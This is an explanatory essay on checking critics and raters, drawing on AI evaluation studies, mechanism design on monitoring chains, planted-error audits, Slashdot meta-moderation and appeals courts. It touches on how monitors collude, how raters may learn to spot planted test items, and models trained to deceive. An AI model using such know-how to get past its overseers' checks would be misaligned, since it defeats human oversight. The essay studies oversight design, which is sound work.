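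Many of the models' failures seem to come from applying different criteria from the researchers'. Both had the same instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often considered it anyway. With the prompts visible, Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals had different prompts, but only 31% when they shared one. Hiding the shared prompt raised this to 47%, though there were only 18 such pairs.

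The models also gave little weight to novelty, although they could apparently recognise the kind that researchers valued. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own preferences at only −0.22 to 0.12.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures results instead of preferences, and its findings are very different. It gave models a fixed research problem and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The score depends on how much computation a model needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. This shows that some judgments people call "taste" have a right answer once someone can measure the outcome. It doesn't show that the researchers in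 TASTE were wrong, because choosing a worthwhile problem is a different skill from solving a given one.

### Which questions still have an answer

A dismissal raises four questions: whether the verdict is correct, whether the objection is real, whether it is serious enough to justify the dismissal, and whether it addresses what the speaker said. When experts disagree, they often disagree about only one of these.

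Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 identify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what would resolve them.

| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Asking the author |
| One didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Looking it up |
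| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Doing the research |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | An agreed standard |
| Other | 19% | – |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. In those cases, at least one person could be wrong, even about something as subjective as the quality of an idea. The 23% about expectations also have right answers, but nobody knows them yet. The 21% about how to weigh different considerations are the only ones where two fully informed people might still disagree.

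Even in philosophy, experts can agree on whether an objection works. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 951 critiques of positions in fields such as ethics, decision theory and politics. They argue that judging a particular argument is easier than settling the question it bears on. Experts rated how correct each critique is, how central the point it attacks is, how strongly it attacks that point, and how good it is overall.

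Three experts rated two critiques of the same argument and agreed that only one gives a good reason to dismiss it. The argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The other critique is that the second premise makes a moral claim, because it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

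Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) sets out the formula that compares such ratings with those of a human expert:

loss = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

Δ is the difference between the two ratings. "Dead weight" is the irrelevant share of the critique, and "single issue" measures how far the critique sticks to one point. If the expert rates the critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall rating and clarity count, with equal weight. Measured against the ratings of the dataset's main rater, Opus 4's loss on the bad critique was 0.73, and the other two experts' losses were 0.02 and 0.045.

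Four experts agreed more closely on whether a critique of approval voting was correct than on how strong it was. In approval voting, people can vote for as many candidates as they like, and the original position was that this lets them be honest without having to think strategically. The critique was that someone who likes two candidates almost equally may still need to leave one out to help the other win. The experts rated its correctness between 0.96 and 1, but its strength between 0.55 and 0.94.

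Even this difference may be smaller than it looks. The expert who rated the critique's strength highest gave it one of the lowest ratings for centrality, and the four overall ratings were all between 0.27 and 0.35. Cooper and colleagues compare only the product of strength and centrality, because raters can divide the same judgment between the two in different ways. Disagreement about an objection's weight can therefore come from the rating form as well as from the raters' values.

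Whether an objection addresses what the speaker said usually has an answer too, though people can reasonably disagree when the speaker was vague or sarcastic.

When the organiser sets a standard, raters can be right or wrong about how serious an objection is. Under OSVerify's instructions, for example, the same gap in a proof is fatal for one set of problems and minor for another. Without such a standard, two raters who disagree about whether a paper is novel enough may both be judging reasonably. The verdict then has no single right answer either, because it depends on how serious the objection is.

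### Keeping the disagreement in the label

An organiser can record the share of raters who gave each label instead of choosing a single label, but these shares should not include mistakes. For one pair of statements in VariErr, 72 of 100 earlier crowdworkers had said that the second followed from the first, 25 had chosen "neutral", and 3 had chosen "contradiction". Weber-Genzel and colleagues' second round found that "contradiction" was an error, so a model trained on the crowd's shares would learn that error as if it were a reasonable minority view.

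Estimating the shares also requires many raters. If 70% of experts would call a dismissal warranted, three randomly chosen experts will still be unanimous 37% of the time, which hides the disagreement. This is one argument for collecting raters' reasons as well as their votes, since a single well-argued dissent can show that a second label is defensible.

A model that judges dismissals can learn directly from the shares. If q is the share of raters who said "warranted" and p is the probability that the model gives to that label, a common training loss is:

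loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

When q is 0.7, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, if the model also predicts 0.7. A prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.39. If the organiser had replaced the votes with the majority label, q would be 1, and training would push the model towards certainty. Training on the vote shares teaches the model to predict when experts will be divided, so that it can send those cases to a person.

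The share of experts who would uphold an objection is harder to use as a reward for a critic. Suppose 95% of experts would uphold one objection and 60% would uphold another. A reward based on the majority label is the same for both. A reward equal to the share is higher for the first, so the critic may learn to avoid contested objections, even when they matter most.

A better reward might depend only on whether the objection is real and addresses what the speaker said. The critic would then report separately how experts are likely to divide over how serious the objection is, and whoever decides what to do with the claim could apply their own standard. None of these studies trained a critic this way. Such training would still need reliable labels for whether objections are real, and a critic could be rewarded for true but trivial ones.

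## Who rates the second-order raters?

The person who answers even a narrow question, such as whether an objection is real, may be careless or wrong. If critics need raters because critics are unreliable, the raters seem to need raters too, and so on without end. In practice every scheme stops at a final rater, and we can trust its labels only as far as we have reason to trust that rater.

### Guards for the guards

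The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), using an example from the Roman poet Juvenal. Juvenal thought it useless to set guards over a wife because nobody could trust the guards. A second set of guards would need a third, and so on, and Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

Hurwicz considers an arrangement workable if participants gain less by breaking its rules than by keeping them. An equilibrium can fail this test because it rules out gains only from other permitted moves, so a participant might still gain by cheating. Peer prediction has the same gap. Its proofs cover different ways of choosing labels, but a real rater might also be able to look up a colleague's answers.

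He describes several ways in which a finite number of guards can be enough:

- A physical device does the job, like the spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit.
- Someone with power over the lower guards is honest by conviction. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors".
- The people whom bad guards harm can remove the guards' supervisors, as voters can.
- Catching cheats serves someone's own interests. In one of his examples, officials broke up a bribery ring with a sting operation that also advanced their careers.
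- The guards watch each other in a circle. The second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

A program that runs a test is the closest thing second-order raters have to tyre spikes, and a trusted expert can act as an intervenor. The circle is the weakest idea on the list because Hurwicz assumes that watching works. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) objects that guards in a circle have some power over their own monitors and can agree to protect each other.

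Strulovici also showed how a long chain of monitors can collapse. In his model, each monitor can pay to investigate the previous one, though investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing. A monitor who discovers that the previous one made a false accusation can report it for a reward or take a bribe to hide it. To prevent the bribe, the reward must satisfy:

reward ≥ previous monitor's fine + (chance of a false accusation × own fine)

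A large reward tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. Only a large fine can deter that, and then the next monitor needs an even larger reward. If rewards are limited at all, this escalation must end at some level, where the monitor has no reason to investigate honestly. The monitor below then has nothing to fear, so honest monitoring fails at each level back to the start of the chain.

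The proof assumes that monitors care only about their own payoffs and that neighbours can always strike a deal. Strulovici takes the result as a sign that institutions need some people who behave ethically, as Hurwicz's intervenors do. AI raters don't take bribes, but a chain of copies of one model can also fail, because the copies miss the same errors.

### Questions with known answers

One way to end the chain is to test the monitor on questions whose answers the employer already knows. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Bob has no reason to count if she pays him a flat wage, and he will invent mismatches if she pays him for reporting them.

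In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. If she takes money one night in ten, she could follow Rahman's payment rule by paying $10 for a correct "mismatch" and $1.11 for a correct "no mismatch". Bob then averages $2 a night if he counts the till, but only $1 if he always reports a mismatch or never does.

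Employers already test workers by planting items whose correct answers are known. Airport security managers project images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known. An organiser could likewise slip in dismissals based on invented faults and see whether raters uphold them. Unlike the random checks that Gao and colleagues propose, this doesn't require an expert to relabel anything afterwards. But it fails if someone tells raters which items are planted, or if they learn to recognise them.

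Checking second-order raters also requires a set of reliable answers. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built one from questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. For the programming set, they asked GPT-4 to add a subtle bug to working programs, ran tests to confirm that the programs no longer worked, and kept 325 that GPT-4 then failed to recognise as faulty. They added 325 correct programs. For each program, GPT-4 wrote one argument that the program was correct and another that it was wrong. Two programmers judged whether each program was correct, then looked for faults in both arguments.

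Those judgments of arguments are second-order labels. For about half of the programs left in the set (323 of 648), the programmers found problems in the argument for the correct verdict.

The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) reports how eight models from 2024 and 2025 did on these arguments. The table compares the best model with the human experts.

| Task | Best model | Experts |
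|---|---|---|
| Say whether the argument's verdict is correct (F1) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Explain what is wrong with an argument for the wrong verdict | 77% | 60% |
| Explain what is wrong with a bad argument for the right verdict | 40% | 26% |

A model can do the first task without judging the argument, by deciding for itself whether the program works. Only the last task separates a warranted dismissal from a lucky one, and everyone did badly at it. Newer models would probably score higher, but the experts' score of 26% is a problem for the answer key. A Claude model compared each explanation with one written by a single programmer, so a low score may mean that the argument had several faults and two people picked different ones. The answer key is therefore least reliable for the judgments that second-order raters most need to get right.

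Medicine had a similar problem. Two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions, typically spending about half an hour on each, and for 97 questions neither chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues left those out of their tests, so a "known" answer in this set is one that the exam's author and at least one of two clinicians agreed on. The clinicians' expectations may also have affected their judgments. After hearing that the AI model had done badly on these questions, one clinician agreed with it 58% of the time, down from 69%, although the others' agreement hardly changed.

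Raters who catch planted errors may still miss natural ones. For a set of graduate-level science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked experts to write flawed solutions that could fool a non-expert with internet access. Each solution had to reach a wrong answer and contain one clear first error. A naturally flawed solution may rest on several doubtful steps, none of them clearly the first error, or reach the right answer despite a mistake. The planted bugs in the programming set are ones that GPT-4 missed, but they may not be hard for other raters to find.

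Recchia and colleagues add that models trained to deceive or to win debates may make different errors from the ones in their sets. Planted errors can also be easier to catch, as in Mahmud's tests, so a good score on them is better evidence that a rater is paying attention than that the rater's labels are right.

### Users who judge each other

Slashdot had no answer key, so it relied on its users to check each other's ratings. Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of the site's records from 2003. Users in good standing received five moderation points at a time and had three days to use them. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one, and the moderator had to choose a reason, such as "Insightful" or "Troll". Meta-moderators then saw the comment and the reason, and marked the decision fair or unfair. Slashdot used these marks to exclude bad moderators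 and give good ones more points.

When a moderator lowers a comment's score, that is a kind of dismissal, and a meta-moderator who marks the decision "fair" upholds it. In the two months, 18,799 meta-moderators gave 1,576,937 marks, while moderators made 293,608 decisions. Each decision received more than five marks on average, so a single careless meta-moderator had little influence.

Meta-moderators agreed with the moderators 92% of the time overall. They approved of 94% of the decisions to raise a score but only 77% of the decisions to lower one. Only 453 moderators, about 2%, had more than half of the marks on their decisions go against them.

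Some of this agreement may reflect deference or shared tastes, since meta-moderators saw each decision before judging it and belonged to the same community as the moderators. Lampe and Resnick suggest asking a random sample of users what score a comment deserves, which would be a partly independent check. The rater filter on Community Notes is even more circular, since raters help set the standard they have to meet.

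Slashdot's second-order labels also did little to correct comment scores. A mark of "unfair" counted against the moderator, but the comment's score stayed the same until another moderator happened to reverse the decision. When at least two-thirds of the marks on a decision were "unfair", another moderator reversed it 34% of the time if it had raised the score and 40% if it had lowered the score.

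Moderators were least likely to reverse unfair reductions for the lowest-scoring comments. They reversed 57% of these reductions for comments with a score of 4, but only 25% for comments at −1, the lowest score, probably because many moderators, like other readers, hid low-scoring comments. A system that uses second-order labels only to choose better critics can therefore leave most of the bad dismissals it detects uncorrected.

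### A final authority that checks only part

Courts end the regress by giving one body the final decision, and keep its workload manageable by limiting what it re-examines. In US federal appeals courts, the standard of review depends on the kind of ruling the trial judge made.

| Standard | Applies to | The appeals court overturns the ruling if |
|---|---|---|
| De novo ("afresh") | Questions of law, such as what a statute means | It would have decided differently |
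| Clear error | Findings of fact, such as whether a witness was truthful | It is firmly convinced that the finding is a mistake |
| Abuse of discretion | Judgment calls, such as whether to admit a piece of evidence | The decision was unreasonable or rested on a legal error |

The Supreme Court explained the second standard in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson had applied to run a small city's recreation programme, and a trial judge found that the selection committee had turned her down because she was a woman. An appeals court reviewed the record and concluded the opposite. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding, holding that when the evidence supports two reasonable accounts, choosing either one can't be a clear error.

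Appeals courts defer to trial judges on facts partly because the trial judge watched the witnesses, while the appeals judges have only the transcript. Hearing the evidence again would also take a lot of resources and probably add little accuracy. Neither reason applies to questions of law. Several appeals judges can interpret a statute at least as well as one trial judge. Different judges also need to follow the same rule, and the appeals court's interpretation binds later cases, so a mistake in it would spread.

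An organiser of second-order labels could divide the work in a similar way. A final reviewer should decide afresh what the standard means, for example whether a missing argument makes a proof invalid, because a rater who misunderstands it may mislabel hundreds of dismissals. Once the standard is clear, the reviewer can accept the raters' close calls about seriousness unless those calls are unreasonable.

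The case for deferring to a rater is weaker when the question is whether a fault exists. Unlike a trial judge, who watches the witnesses, a rater usually has no evidence that the reviewer lacks, since both can read the same claim and critique. Deferring then only saves money, unless the rater has done work the reviewer can't easily repeat, such as spending a week on a long proof.

*FindTheFlaws* used a small version of this arrangement. A university lecturer in computer science ruled on the 32 programs where the two programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label. The lecturer did not review the programs on which everyone had agreed. Appeals courts have the same limitation, because they hear only the cases that someone brings. An author may appeal an unfair dismissal, but when a rater overturns a correct dismissal, there may be nobody with a reason to complain.

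A final authority can also be wrong. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final".

### How many labels to audit

A final reviewer can also choose labels at random, which covers the cases nobody appeals. If raters don't know which labels the reviewer will check, even a few audits can make carelessness a bad bet. It stops paying when:

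audit rate × chance of detection × penalty ≥ effort saved

Suppose a careless label saves a rater $0.50 worth of effort, an audit detects carelessness half the time, and being caught costs the rater $10. If auditors check 10% of labels, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.50 × $10 = $0.50, which equals the saving. At any higher audit rate, a careless label costs the rater more than it saves, on average.

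| Chance of detection | Penalty | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 | 10% |
| 50% | $2 | 50% |
| 10% | $10 | 50% |
| 10% | $2 | No rate is high enough |

Carelessness may be hard to detect when most dismissals are warranted, because a rater who upholds every one will usually be right. Fines are limited too, since a rater who earns a few dollars an hour can quit rather than pay $10. The main penalty for being caught is often losing future work, which matters more to raters who expect to stay.

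Auditors make mistakes as well. If an audit also penalises 10% of careful labels, the deterrent is only the difference between 50% and 10%, and the required audit rate rises to 12.5%. Careful raters then lose an average of about $0.13 per label, and some may leave.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such incentives can work in practice. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent agencies repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid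 the auditors bonuses for accuracy.

The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the plants cut their emissions. The reform changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the repeat measurements achieved alone. But the results show that checks can improve the level below without an endless series of further checks. They also suggest that critics shouldn't choose or pay their own raters.

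The audit calculation leaves out raters who are careful but still make mistakes. If careful raters are right 85% of the time, 1,000 of their labels include about 150 mistakes. A perfect auditor who checks 10% of the labels will correct about 15 of those mistakes and leave about 135. Penalties won't reduce that number, because someone who believes a persuasive false objection after studying it will probably believe the next one too. These raters need clearer instructions, better evidence or narrower questions.

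An audit can at least estimate how many labels are wrong. If the auditor finds 15 mistakes in 100 randomly chosen labels, the true error rate is probably between 9% and 23%. That is precise enough to decide whether to train a model on the labels, provided the auditor doesn't make the same mistakes as the raters.

### Another level or another rater?

An organiser with spare money could add a level of review, hire more raters for the same level, or buy some gold labels. In an invented example, raters have labelled 1,000 dismissals, 85% of them correctly. The organiser can afford either 2,000 more labels from such raters or 200 from an expert who is always right but costs ten times as much per label. The table shows how many of the 1,000 final labels would be correct under each option.

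| Extra spending | Raters err independently | One dismissal in ten fools every rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 850 |
| Two more levels, each able to overrule the last | 850 | 850 |
| Two more raters and a majority vote | 939 | 892 |
| Expert labels for 200 random dismissals | 880 | 880 |

The extra levels don't improve accuracy here because the reviewers are no better than the raters. Whether the last reviewer ignores the earlier labels or every reviewer defers to the first rater, the result is one person's opinion, which is right 85% of the time. A new level helps only if reading someone else's judgment makes the reviewer more accurate. To match the majority vote in the first column, the last reviewer would have to be right 94% of the time.

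Reviewers do sometimes beat a vote of equal effort, but the third-level critics in Wen and colleagues' experiments did so only narrowly.

*Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compares two ways of marking objects in aerial and satellite images. A majority vote among raters who worked separately was more accurate than one person's marks that others then checked in turn, perhaps because the earlier marks influenced the reviewers. However, both methods missed objects about equally often. Some objects were hidden in shadow or blended into the background, and groups missed them just as individuals did.

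Having a reviewer check one annotator's labels is usually cheaper than collecting independent labels from two. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) estimates that using two annotators and a reviewer costs roughly twice as much as using one annotator and a reviewer. But with only one annotator, the organiser has no independent labels to compare.

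Extra raters also soon stop helping much. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict which repeat labels on images would disagree with the majority. They could skip more than 35% of the repeats and still keep over 99.9% of the majority labels. However, they compared their results with the majority vote, so a mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct. The money saved on repeats could pay for gold labels, which would help catch such mistakes.

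An expert who reviews only the dismissals on which raters disagree will miss every mistake the raters share. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) therefore recommends also reviewing some of the items on which annotators agree. In the invented example, if three raters err independently, an expert who checks 100 of their unanimous labels should expect to find fewer than one mistake. If every rater misjudges the same one dismissal in ten, the expert should expect to find about 12. Hiring more raters of the same kind would then waste money, and the organiser should pay for expert labels or look for raters who make different mistakes.
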